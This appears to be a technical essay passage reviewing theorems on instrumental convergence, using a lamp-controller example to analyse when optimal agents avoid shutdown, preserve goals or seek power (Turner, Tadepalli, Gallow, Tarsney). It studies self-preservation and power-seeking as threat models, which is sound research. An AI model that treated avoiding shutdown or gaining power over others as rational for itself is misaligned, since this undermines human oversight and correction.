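The second condition rules out overlapping copies. Suppose one action can lead to histories a and b, and another to c, d and e. We can count only one of the pairs {c, d} and {d, e} as a copy of {a, b}, because exchanging a with c and b with d to turn {a, b} into {c, d} also turns {d, e} into {b, e}. The theorem therefore guarantees a ratio of only 1 to 1. If all five histories have different utilities, the best of them is c, d or e in three-fifths of the variants, so the true ratio is 3 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a fractional version of the theorem would give such ratios in general.

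In a deterministic environment, if k histories can follow one action and m different histories can follow the other, the second option set contains m/k (rounded down) copies of the first.

### The proof

Applying the same swap to a lottery and a utility function doesn't change the expected utility, because the inner product has the same terms in a different order. So V(φX, φu) = V(X, u) for any swap φ and option set X.

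Now take a variant u that favours S, and apply φᵢ to it. In the new variant φᵢu, the copy Bᵢ has the value that S used to have, and S has the value that Bᵢ used to have:

V(Bᵢ, φᵢu) = V(S, u) and V(S, φᵢu) = V(Bᵢ, u).

Since Bᵢ lies inside B, its best lottery can't be better than the best in B. This gives

V(B, φᵢu) ≥ V(S, u) > V(B, u) ≥ V(S, φᵢu).

The new variant therefore favours B. A swap never turns two different variants into the same one, because repeating it recovers the original. So with one swap, at least as many variants favour B as favour S.

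When there are several swaps, we also have to check that no two of them produce the same variant. Suppose that φᵢ turns u into v and φⱼ turns w into the same v, where u and w both favour S. Under v, the copy Bᵢ has value V(S, u). The swap φᵢ left Bⱼ alone, so Bⱼ still has value V(Bⱼ, u), which is at most V(B, u) and hence less than V(S, u). Bᵢ is therefore strictly better than Bⱼ under v. The same argument, starting from w and φⱼ, shows that Bⱼ is strictly better than Bᵢ under v, which is a contradiction.

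If a variants favour S, the n swaps therefore produce n × a different variants that favour B, which proves the theorem.

Without this last check, the ratio can be wrong. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial decision rule for a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The rule takes the numbers 1, 2 and 3, one for each outcome, and picks death for three of the six possible assignments. In each of these three, swapping death's number with the cherry's or the apple's makes the rule pick survival. But the six swaps lead to only three different assignments, two swaps to each, so the ratio of death to survival is 3 to 3 instead of 2 to 4. An expected-utility maximiser can't behave like this, because after each swap the fruit that received death's number is strictly better than the other fruit, so a cherry swap and an apple swap can't lead to the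 same assignment.

### Four swaps for the lamp

When the wire is sound, S contains only the lottery that puts probability 1 on 000, and B contains four lotteries, which put probability 1 on 100, 101, 110 and 111 respectively. Swapping 000 with any one of these four histories leaves the other three unchanged, so B contains four copies of S.

The first row of the table is a variant of the invented utility function from the loose-wire example. It gives the highest utility, 10, to 000, so the controller shuts down. The other rows show what the four swaps do to it.

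| Swap | 000 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 (shutdown) |
| 000 and 100 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 000 and 101 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 000 and 110 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 000 and 111 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

In each swapped variant, the best reachable history is the one that traded places with 000, so we can identify the swap and undo it to recover the variant we started from. No swap changes the utilities of the three unreachable histories.

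### Why ties weaken the claim

The invented function has eight different utilities, so no variant can tie. Other functions repeat some numbers, which makes their orbits smaller and allows ties.

| Utility function | Variants in its orbit | Favour action 2 | Favour shutdown | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented one | 40,320 | 32,256 | 8,064 | 0 |
| Number of lit steps, or of dark steps | 1,120 | 800 | 152 | 168 |
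| 1 if the lamp ends dark, otherwise 0 | 70 | 35 | 1 | 34 |
| The same number for every history | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, at least four times as many variants favour action 2 as favour shutdown. But the share of all variants that favour action 2 can still be below four-fifths. It is half in the third row and zero in the last.

The theorem does imply a bound on weak preference, which means favouring action 2 or being indifferent. Suppose that, of the variants in an orbit, *a* favour shutdown, *b* favour action 2 and *t* are indifferent. The theorem gives *b* ≥ 4*a*, so the orbit has at least 5*a* members. At most one-fifth of them therefore favour shutdown, and at least four-fifths weakly prefer action 2. With *n* copies instead of four, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) weakly prefer action 2.

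The one variant in the third row that favours shutdown gives 1 to the four histories that begin with a dark reading. Many of the ties in that row occur because the controller can achieve the goal perfectly after either first press. We can't predict the first press from a tie alone, so anyone who uses the four-fifths figure to predict it also has to say how the controller breaks ties.

### When there is a third action

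The proof compares two option sets. If a third action is available, most utility functions still favour the larger of these sets over the smaller, but the larger set may contain the best option overall less often than the smaller one does.

Suppose action 1 leads to outcome 1, action 2 leads to outcome 2, and action 3 tosses a coin between outcomes 2 and 3. Assign the utilities 10, 6 and 0 to the outcomes in all six possible orders. Action 1 is better than action 2 in three cases and worse in the other three. But action 1 is the best of the three actions in three cases, action 2 in two, and action 3 in one. Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 changes the third action's lottery, so actions 1 and 2 aren't interchangeable when action 3 is available.

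When Turner and Tadepalli count how often each option set contains the best option, they therefore require each swap to leave the full set of available lotteries unchanged. In a deterministic environment, a swap between reachable histories always leaves that set unchanged.

### The same count for preferences

Someone who starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may be uneasy about counting utility functions, which only represent preference orderings. Turner showed that counting the orderings instead gives the same fractions.

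Let φ be any rearrangement of the outcomes. The permuted ordering ranks M above L exactly when the original ordering ranks φ(M) above φ(L). For example, the controller with the invented utilities is indifferent between 000 for certain and an even gamble on 101 and 001. If φ swaps 000 and 101, the permuted ordering ranks 101 for certain equal to an even gamble on 000 and 001.

Suppose the original ordering satisfies the axioms, so that some utility function u represents it. The lottery φ(L) gives the outcome φ(o) the probability that L gave to o. Its expected utility under u is therefore the sum, over all outcomes o, of L's probability for o times u(φ(o)). This sum is also the expected utility of L under the function that assigns u(φ(o)) to each outcome o. That function assigns the same numbers as u in a different order, so it is a permuted variant of u. It represents the permuted ordering,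 which therefore satisfies the axioms too.

Different variants represent different orderings. Two functions represent the same ordering only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Variants of one function all have the same highest and lowest numbers, so unless the function is constant, the multiple must be 1 and the constant 0, which makes the two variants identical. For the lamp, therefore, at least four-fifths of the permuted versions of any ordering that satisfies the axioms rank the best lottery after action 2 at least as high as shutdown.

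Turner's first version of this argument contained a mistake, which a reader, Edouard Harris, found by working through a small example. The definition of a permuted ordering and the formula for its utility function applied the permutation in opposite directions. Turner corrected the definition. As Harris noted, the mistake did not affect the main result, because that result needs only a one-to-one match between orderings and utility functions, and with finitely many outcomes the proportions are the same in either direction.

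Abram Demski thought that this work could formalise the disputed idea of goal-directedness, because most orderings of observation histories favour staying alive, while orderings of action-observation histories show no such pattern. This contrast is useful for comparing kinds of preference, but it doesn't establish whether a particular agent is goal-directed. A controller that aims for a dark lamp and shuts down at once pursues its goal as effectively as one that aims for light.

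### The earlier version for Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues first proved their results for agents that collect rewards in a Markov decision process. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives immediately. Each policy has a visit distribution, a vector f that lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. If r is the vector of rewards, the policy's expected total discounted reward is f · r.

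So f replaces the lottery and r replaces the utility function. The entries of f add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, but the proof above never used the assumption that probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the lamp runs forever, and its state is "dead" (dark with disconnected buttons), "dark" (with working buttons) or "lit". There is also a starting state that the controller leaves at its first press and never revisits. With γ = 1/2, staying in the dead state gives it two discounted visits. A controller that starts in the lit state has three fixed policies:

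| Policy from the lit state | Visits to lit | Visits to dark |
|---|---|---|
| Stay lit | 2 | 0 |
| Go dark and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The visit distribution for alternating is a weighted average of those for the other two policies, so alternating is never strictly better than both. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated and ignore it when they look for copies.

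Exchanging "dead" and "lit" turns the dead state's only visit distribution into the one for staying lit. The lit state therefore offers a copy of the dead state's visit distribution and one other. By the theorem on options, if the visit distributions available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, then at every discount factor the first action is optimal for at least as many permuted reward functions as the second. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the states that follow these two actions by any other route. The lamp meets this condition because only action 1 leads to the dead state and only action 2 leads to the other two.

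This guarantees a ratio of only 1 to 1, because the path that ends in the dark state passes through the lit state first and so isn't a second copy. If γ = 1/2 and the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, pressing 2 is best with probability 7/12.

### Average reward and shutdown

Exact copies of whole paths are rare in larger environments. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the states it keeps visiting matter. In the lamp example, these are the dead state after shutdown and the dark or lit state after action 2. Action 2 therefore offers two copies of what shutdown offers, which matches the probability of 2/3 found earlier.

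Their main theorem covers this case. If one set of long-run destinations contains a copy of another, then ending up in the first set is at least as good for the agent under most permuted reward functions. The remaining destinations (except dominated ones, which the theorem ignores) must not share any states with either set. As a corollary, if the agent can reach at least two states in which it can stay forever, most reward functions don't favour ending up in any particular one of them.

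A robot can stand still in the middle of a room forever, so the corollary implies that it will tend not to end up there, though it may cross the middle on its way elsewhere. Shutdown is a special case because the robot can't leave it, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. Moving towards the ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other destinations within reach, so most reward functions favour surviving.

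The original corollary gave a bound of one-half. Turner and Tadepalli improved it to n/(n + 1), where n is the number of copies. For example, in a small environment with one shutdown state and at least three other states where the agent can stay forever, at least three-quarters of the variants of every reward function make avoiding shutdown optimal.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by averaging over reward functions how well it could do from a given state. For a state s and a probability distribution over reward functions R,

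POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about that reward. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this total puts POWER on the same scale as a single reward.

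If the lamp's rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the dead state has POWER 1/2 and the lit state has POWER 2/3, whatever the discount factor. In the dead state, the controller receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. In the lit state, it can choose the larger of two rewards from the next step on, and the larger averages 2/3. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average, so pressing 2 seeks more POWER than shutting down.

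A state's POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the dead state is certain to have reward 1 and every other state reward 0, its POWER is 1 and the lit state's is 0. Turner and colleagues therefore permute distributions in the same way as reward functions. If one state's visit distributions contain a copy of another's, then at least as many permuted distributions give the first state more POWER as give the second more. We can't always chain these comparisons. Most permuted distributions may rank state 2 above state 1, and most may rank state 3 above state 2, but these needn't be the same distributions.

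Empowerment is an older measure from information theory. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about a fixed number of steps ahead. Turner and colleagues object that this ignores control over what happens before then. For example, if a fault in the lamp fixed the second reading, the controller could still choose the third. Its empowerment over the third reading would be unchanged, although it could produce only two histories after action 2 instead of four.

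POWER has a related weakness, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win. They also describe an agent with an astronomically large number of actions, only one of which leads to each of two desirable states. POWER counts both states as available, although an agent that learns by trial and error would almost never find them. They suggest an alternative measure that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

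### More POWER, but less often the best choice

Optimal agents do not necessarily tend to seek POWER, though the definition might suggest that they do. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with POWER 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniform and the agent is almost perfectly patient, going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going northeast with probability 2/3.

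We can get these numbers from a building with five rooms. The agent starts in room 1. North leads to room 2, where the agent can stay forever or move on to room 3. Northeast leads straight to room 3. From room 3, the agent must move on to room 4 or room 5, and it can stay forever in either.

From room 2, the agent can end up in the best of three rooms, and the largest of three uniform rewards averages 3/4. From room 3, it can end up in the better of two, with an average of 2/3. But going north is best only if room 2 has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, room 4 or 5 has the highest reward, and going through room 2 means spending a step in a room with a lower reward.

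Room 2 has more POWER because POWER depends on how much the agent could get. To predict which route the agent will choose, we need to know how often each route is best. This difference matters here because both routes lead to rooms 4 and 5. Turner and colleagues prove that when the two actions at a fork lead to entirely separate destinations, and one set of destinations contains a copy of the other, the same action tends both to be optimal for average reward and to seek more POWER. Shutdown is usually such a fork. A detour to acquire a resource may not be, if the agent could reach the same destinations without it, so we can't assume that an agent will tend to choose every action that increases its POWER.

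### What the proof assumed

Someone who wants to apply the orbit theorem to a new model should check the following assumptions.

1. There are finitely many outcomes, and each option set contains finitely many lotteries. Every orbit is then finite, and every option set has a best lottery.
2. The agent ranks option sets by the highest expected utility they contain. (Some weaker decision rules lead to similar counts, as a later section explains.)
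3. Changing the utility function doesn't change the option sets. This fails if someone reads the agent's goal and alters the environment in response, or if the goal will change later.
4. The bigger option set contains n copies of the smaller one. This depends on what counts as an outcome. It can also depend on chance, which is the subject of the next section.
5. Each swap leaves the other copies alone. If the copies overlap, the guaranteed ratio is lower.
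6. Every variant that a swap produces is an admissible utility function, and each variant counts once. Suppose the controller must add up one reward for dark readings and another for lit ones. Exchanging the utilities of 000 and 101 then usually gives a function that isn't such a sum, so the proof doesn't apply. Even when every variant is admissible, counting each one once doesn't make them equally likely in practice.
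7. If there are more than two actions and the claim is about the best option overall, each swap must leave the complete set of available lotteries unchanged.

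## Checking the result when outcomes depend on chance

When the wire is sound, each of the lamp controller's options leads to a single certain history, and a swap can turn any certain history into any other. But if outcomes depend on chance, there may be no relabelling that matches the smaller option set to part of the larger one. The orbit theorem then doesn't apply, and the smaller set can be favoured more often than the larger one.

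### A lamp with a random last reading

Suppose a fault makes the third reading a coin toss unless the controller has shut down. Shutdown still gives 000 for certain. After action 2, the second press controls the second reading, but the third press has no effect. The controller can therefore choose either equal chances of 100 and 101 or equal chances of 110 and 111.

Relabelling moves probabilities to other histories but doesn't change the probabilities themselves. It can't turn a guaranteed history into an even gamble, so action 2 offers no copy of shutdown's lottery, even though action 2 offers two lotteries and shutdown offers only one.

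Suppose the five reachable histories have utilities 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0 in some order. There are 60 different arrangements, which we can sort by the utility of 000.

| Utility of 000 | Share of all arrangements | Value of the better gamble | Share of all arrangements that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | At most 0.8 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 1/5 | At most 0.85 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | 1/5 | 0.95 if 1 and 0.9 are in the same gamble, otherwise 0.5 | 2/15 |
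| 0 | 2/5 | At least 0.8 | 0 |

In the third row, the history with utility 1 is equally likely to share its gamble with any of the other three, so it shares with the history with utility 0.9 a third of the time. Shutdown is optimal in the other two-thirds of cases. In total, shutdown is optimal in 8/15 of the arrangements.

If we subtract each utility from 1, we get 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 1, and 3/5 of the arrangements favour action 2. The first set of utilities has three good outcomes and two terrible ones, so a guaranteed outcome is often good enough and a gamble risks a zero. The second set has only two good outcomes, so the controller will usually gamble to get one of them.

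The loose wire from earlier sections is less of a problem. Action 2 can't make any history more than 90% likely, so again it offers no copy of shutdown. But pressing 2 and then 1 twice gives 100 with probability 0.9 and 000 with probability 0.1. If a utility function favours shutdown, it must give 000 a higher utility than 100. Swapping these two utilities makes action 2 better than shutdown, so in every orbit at least as many variants favour action 2 as favour shutdown.

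The ratio of four to one no longer holds. Suppose one of the eight histories has utility 0 and the other seven have utility 1. If 000 is the bad history, the controller should press 2. If 100 is the bad history, the controller should shut down, because pressing 2 leaves some chance of 100 whatever it does next. The two choices tie in the other six variants. A copy is therefore enough to guarantee that shutdown doesn't win in most variants, but it isn't necessary. Someone whose environment fails the copy condition has to examine the lotteries directly.

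### Drawing the utilities at random

When different orbits give different results, a probability distribution over utility functions can still provide an answer. If the utilities are independent draws from one normal distribution, the controller with the random last reading presses 2 with a probability of about 63%. If action 2 instead offered a choice between two certain histories, the probability would be 67%.

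To derive the 63%, let s be the utility of 000 and let x and y be the expected utilities of the two gambles. We can set the variance of each utility to 1. Each gamble averages two independent utilities, so x and y have variance 1/2. The differences s − x and s − y then each have variance 3/2 and covariance 1, which gives a correlation of 2/3. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = 2/3, this gives a probability of shutdown of about 0.37, which leaves 63% for the two gambles.

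Gallow studies random draws of this kind. His agent, Sia, has randomly sampled desires if the utilities of all outcomes have the same mean μ, are distributed symmetrically around μ, and are independent of one another. The distributions are also continuous, which prevents ties between different lotteries. For some results, he also assumes that all the utilities come from the same normal distribution.

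Under the first set of assumptions, given any two different lotteries, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, but a shorter argument is to reflect every utility around μ, so that μ + x becomes μ − x. The reflected utility function is just as likely as the original, and it reverses Sia's preference between the two lotteries.

A single lottery therefore has at most a one-half probability of being the best of several, since it would have to beat each of its rivals. A choice among several lotteries is at least as likely to beat a single lottery as to lose to it. Under these assumptions, noise can weaken the lamp controller's tendency to survive but can't reverse it. If the two gambles after action 2 each covered ten equally likely histories instead of two, with no history in both, the probability of survival would fall to about 57%. Shutdown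 won in the table above only because those utilities are lopsided, but Gallow's assumptions give equal weight to their mirror image.

### The bias towards leaving less to chance

Two lotteries can be equally likely to beat each other without being equally likely to beat everything else. A lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of random utilities, and averages over many outcomes vary less. If the utilities have standard deviation σ and the lottery has probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

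σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

The square root is the length of the lottery as a vector. It is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even gamble on two outcomes and 0.1 for an even gamble on a hundred. Gallow finds that when utilities are drawn from a normal distribution and the options share no outcomes, a longer vector makes an option more likely to be the best. It also makes the option more likely to be the worst, but that doesn't raise any one rival's chance of being the best enough to cancel the advantage.

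When the last reading is random, for example, shutdown is the best of the three lotteries with probability 36.6%, and each gamble is best with probability 31.7%. Action 2 is still best more often because it offers both gambles.

Gallow's proof has a small gap. It assumes that a longer vector always raises an option's chance of beating its rivals at a given point in its distribution, but this is true only above μ, and below μ the chance falls. We can repair the proof by pairing each value above μ with its reflection below μ. With at least two rivals, the gain above μ is larger than the loss below it. With one rival, the gain and loss cancel, because each of the two lotteries is equally likely to win.

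When n options share no outcomes, each also has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best. This is because an option has a one-half chance of beating any given rival, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the next. The lower bound is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four, but only about two in a million for twenty. A lottery spread very thinly over many outcomes has a chance close to the bound. Its expected utility is almost exactly μ, so it is best only if every rival falls below μ.

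### More choices are not always safer choices

The bias towards actions that allow more choices later, which Gallow illustrates with Take or Wait, can conflict with the bias towards certainty. Suppose one action leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and another leads to a choice among three lotteries that each cover an enormous number of outcomes. Each lottery has an expected utility of about μ, so the agent prefers the first action whenever at least one of its two outcomes has utility above μ, which happens with probability 3/4.

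In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A Sia with normally sampled desires will probably play, because playing can lead to further choices. A bias towards actions that allow more choices is therefore different from a bias towards actions that guarantee them, or towards staying alive.

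We can calculate the size of the effect if the game lasts at most two rounds. Each outcome records when Sia stopped or died, and each has its own utility. Sia can stop at once, play once and stop, or play twice. Playing once gives a 1/6 chance of dying and a 5/6 chance of surviving and then stopping. Playing twice gives a 1/6 chance of dying in the first round, a 5/36 chance of dying in the second, and a 25/36 chance of surviving both. The probability that at least one of these two plans beats stopping at once is about 64%. It would be 50% with only one round, and further rounds would raise it above 64%.

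Gallow expects a sophisticated Sia to play less often than a resolute one, but both should make the same first choice, as in Take or Wait. The amount of detail in the outcomes does matter. If Sia cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead, it would play only if it preferred death, a preference it has with probability one-half.

Chance affects the bias towards keeping one's desires in the same way. In the earlier example, Sia kept its desires with probability 2/3. If keeping them led to a choice between two even gambles instead of two certain outcomes, the probability with normal draws would be 63%, as in the lamp example. Gallow thinks this bias should extend to many other decisions, but not all. For example, if Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons, and pressing it will make Sia want to press the right one instead, Sia can't get what it now wants without changing its desires.

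*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This challenges the calculation's use of Sia's present desires to score everything that happens after those desires change.

None of these biases leads directly to the behavior that worries people. If Sia improves its own thinking, it may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend on how they respond, which is hard to predict. Other agents also force decisions on us, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this last point to argue against inferring that an agent that preserves its options would disempower humanity. This is a good objection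 to a general theorem, but it doesn't show that humans would add to a particular system's options, which depends on the system and on what humans would let it do.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of utilities. He calls a utility function randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, meaning permuting the utilities of the outcomes doesn't change how likely they are. It must be regular, meaning it gives a positive probability to every region of utility functions with positive volume. It must also be almost surely non-uniform, meaning the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. The utilities needn't be independent, and their distribution needn't be the same above and below the mean. A random agent maximises the expectation of such a function and breaks ties by choosing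 at random.

He then defines four senses in which one option set, B, can give more power than another, S. Both sets include the lotteries the agent can produce by randomising.

| Relation | What B must contain | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in S, and at least one other | Is more likely to choose B |
| Interiority | Every lottery in S, and all lotteries close enough to it | Chooses B with probability 1 |
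| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled version of S, and at least one other lottery | Is at least as likely to choose B |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled version of S, and all lotteries close enough to it | Is more likely to choose B |

Suppose action 2 kept the buttons working but left the lamp dark at the first step. After pressing 2, the controller could then still produce 000, as well as 001, 010 and 011. This is a case of inclusion, because the only history that shutdown produces is also available after pressing 2, so no utility function makes shutdown strictly better. If the histories' utilities are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, 000 is the best of the four a quarter of the time, and the controller then tosses a coin to choose between shutdown and action 2. Overall, it presses 2 with probability 7/8. Tarsney suggests that survival often has this structure,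 since a living agent can usually get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

To illustrate interiority, suppose S contains only an even lottery over three outcomes. B lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes, raising the probability of its favourite improves on the even lottery. General resources such as money, energy or computing power could have this effect if they helped with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

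Permuted interiority doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose B over S. Suppose S contains only the lottery (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while B contains all lotteries very close to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Exchanging the first and third outcomes puts the lottery from S inside B, but an agent that values only the first outcome still chooses S.

Free information also expands an option set, since an agent can ignore what it learns. In the lamp with the random last reading, suppose the controller can see the result of the coin toss before its second press. It can still produce both of the original gambles. It can also choose 101 after heads and 110 after tails, or 111 after heads and 100 after tails. With the utilities 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, these extra options reduce the share of arrangements that favour shutdown from 8/15 to 7/15, so a majority now favours action 2.

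This is compatible with Gallow's remark that better thinking may leave more to chance, because his remark applies to improvements with unpredictable side effects. Tarsney's point is about information without such effects. Seeing the coin adds no uncertainty, since every plan is still an even gamble on two histories.

### A larger option set with no advantage

Permuted inclusion is essentially the copy condition from the orbit theorem, and when outcomes depend on chance it may guarantee only equal odds. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) over three outcomes. Going down leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

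Exchanging the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first lower lottery, so the lower set contains a copy of the upper set and one more lottery. Let the outcomes' utilities be u₁, u₂ and u₃. The upper lottery is better than the first lower one by (u₁ − u₂)/6 and better than the second by (u₁ − u₂)/3. The agent should therefore go up if u₁ is larger than u₂, and down if u₂ is larger, even if the second lower lottery is unavailable. By symmetry, the two cases are equally likely.

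The additional lottery makes going down more valuable to agents that would have gone down anyway, but it doesn't change what any agent chooses. An extra history that is certain to occur can't be redundant in this way, because some utility functions rank it above everything else. So when outcomes depend on chance, we need to know where the extra lotteries are as well as how many there are.

### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

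Many pairs of option sets aren't related in any of Tarsney's four ways. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of option sets can predict a random agent's choice, so a single measure of power that ranked them all couldn't predict it either.

With four outcomes, the proof compares two actions. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the other three 1/6 each.

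An agent that is easy to please gives utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while making one good outcome more likely gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/3, while making the good outcome more likely gives it 1/2.

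Suppose the observer knows that the agent is easy to please but doesn't know which outcome is bad. The observer's distribution over utility functions is then symmetric, and the agent always chooses the first action. Under the corresponding distribution for an agent that is hard to please, it always chooses the second. Neither distribution is regular, but regular ones can come as close to them as we like. Any complete ranking must place one action at least as high as the other, but under one of these two distributions a random agent is likely to choose that other action.

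Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, the highest probability that the agent can give an event (any set of outcomes), averaged over all events. In this example, both actions score 31/48, so they are equally powerful by this measure even when we can predict the choice almost perfectly.

Ruling out an outcome is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together. Under Gallow's assumptions, reflecting the utilities around μ reverses this comparison, so each action is best with probability one-half. A similar proof works for the lamp with the random last reading, which has five outcomes, because shutdown is usually better under one set of utilities and action 2 is usually better under its mirror image.

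### Where the two accounts disagree

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney thinks the claim about power contains some truth. Their theorems don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

When an agent chooses between one certain outcome and an even gamble on two others, Gallow's assumptions make it equally likely to choose either option. A random agent in Tarsney's sense may choose the certain outcome with a probability close to 2/3 if two of the three outcomes are good and one is bad, or close to 1/3 if one is good and two are bad. Mere ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't justify assuming that these two kinds of agent are equally common, or that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. Tarsney's weaker assumptions are therefore easier to defend as a description of ignorance, but they leave more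 choices unpredictable.

How outcomes are described matters more. Gallow prefers grand worlds, in which each outcome reveals what the agent chose. The option sets after two different actions then have no outcomes in common, so one can't include the other. Taken strictly, permuted interiority also fails, because no available lottery gives even a tiny probability to an outcome of the other action. Only permuted inclusion remains, and it guarantees no more than equal odds. Tarsney's strongest results therefore require an agent that doesn't care which of two actions it took if they lead to the same result.

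Tarsney accepts that an agent might be intrinsically averse to seeking power, which would rule out any guarantee with probability 1. He suspects that a random agent would still favour power overall, since an intrinsic aversion seems no more likely than an intrinsic attraction. The lamp example supports this only in part, because the controller's tendency to survive disappeared once its utility could depend on every press.

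They also disagree about whether the positive results are interesting. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, it is trivially true that power is valuable, and the same is true of free birthday candles. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take. Thorstad similarly distinguishes between claiming that something would help agents achieve their goals and claiming that they would pursue it. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

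Tarsney replies that his results do have implications for what an agent will sacrifice to gain power. If one position is better than another by interiority, every agent with a non-uniform utility function will accept some risk to reach it. Suppose the better position is worth 0.9, the present one is worth 0.8, and failure is worth 0. The agent will then accept any risk of failure below 1/9. If the present position is worth 0.899, the risk must be below 1/900. The theorem guarantees that some risk is acceptable but doesn't specify how much, so we can't use it to predict whether an agent will seek power when doing so is dangerous.

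### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney argues that predictions become more precise when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can produce every possible lottery, so no other position is better for an expected-utility maximiser. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a slight change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

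We can add a third action to the four-outcome example. It lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The hard-to-please agent would accept up to about a 47% risk of getting utility 0 for a chance at near-absolute power. The other agent can already get everything it wants, so it wouldn't take any risk, even for absolute power. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and for cases where seeking power has very large downsides.

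The argument also depends on what counts as part of an outcome. If outcomes include the agent's own choices, no position gives absolute power, because an agent that has sought power can no longer bring about a history in which it never did. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. This limit might matter to an agent that would prefer a history without power-seeking, though it may not matter to one that cares only about the final state of the world.

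If future systems have to operate among many others of comparable strength, even the most powerful may fall far short of absolute power, and Tarsney thinks we could then learn little about their behavior from his results. But he adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow warns that a bias toward an option doesn't imply a probability that high. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick it. Both points are sound, since a probability near one-half can come from a choice between two actions, such as shutting down or staying on, but doesn't carry over to one particular plan among billions.

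An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone would accept any topping that someone else suggested. Each person can then get any pizza they like, so all of them have absolute power over the order. If people want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power also has reason to take it from others.

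## Moving from a count of utility functions to a prediction about an agent

When the lamp's wire is sound, every orbit contains at least four times as many utility functions that favour action 2 as favour shutdown. An observer who wants to predict the first press also needs to know how likely the controller is to have each of these functions. If all the functions in an orbit are equally likely, the controller is at least four times as likely to favour action 2 as to favour shutdown. If the observer has learned that the controller scores dark steps, they can predict that it will shut down, regardless of the count.

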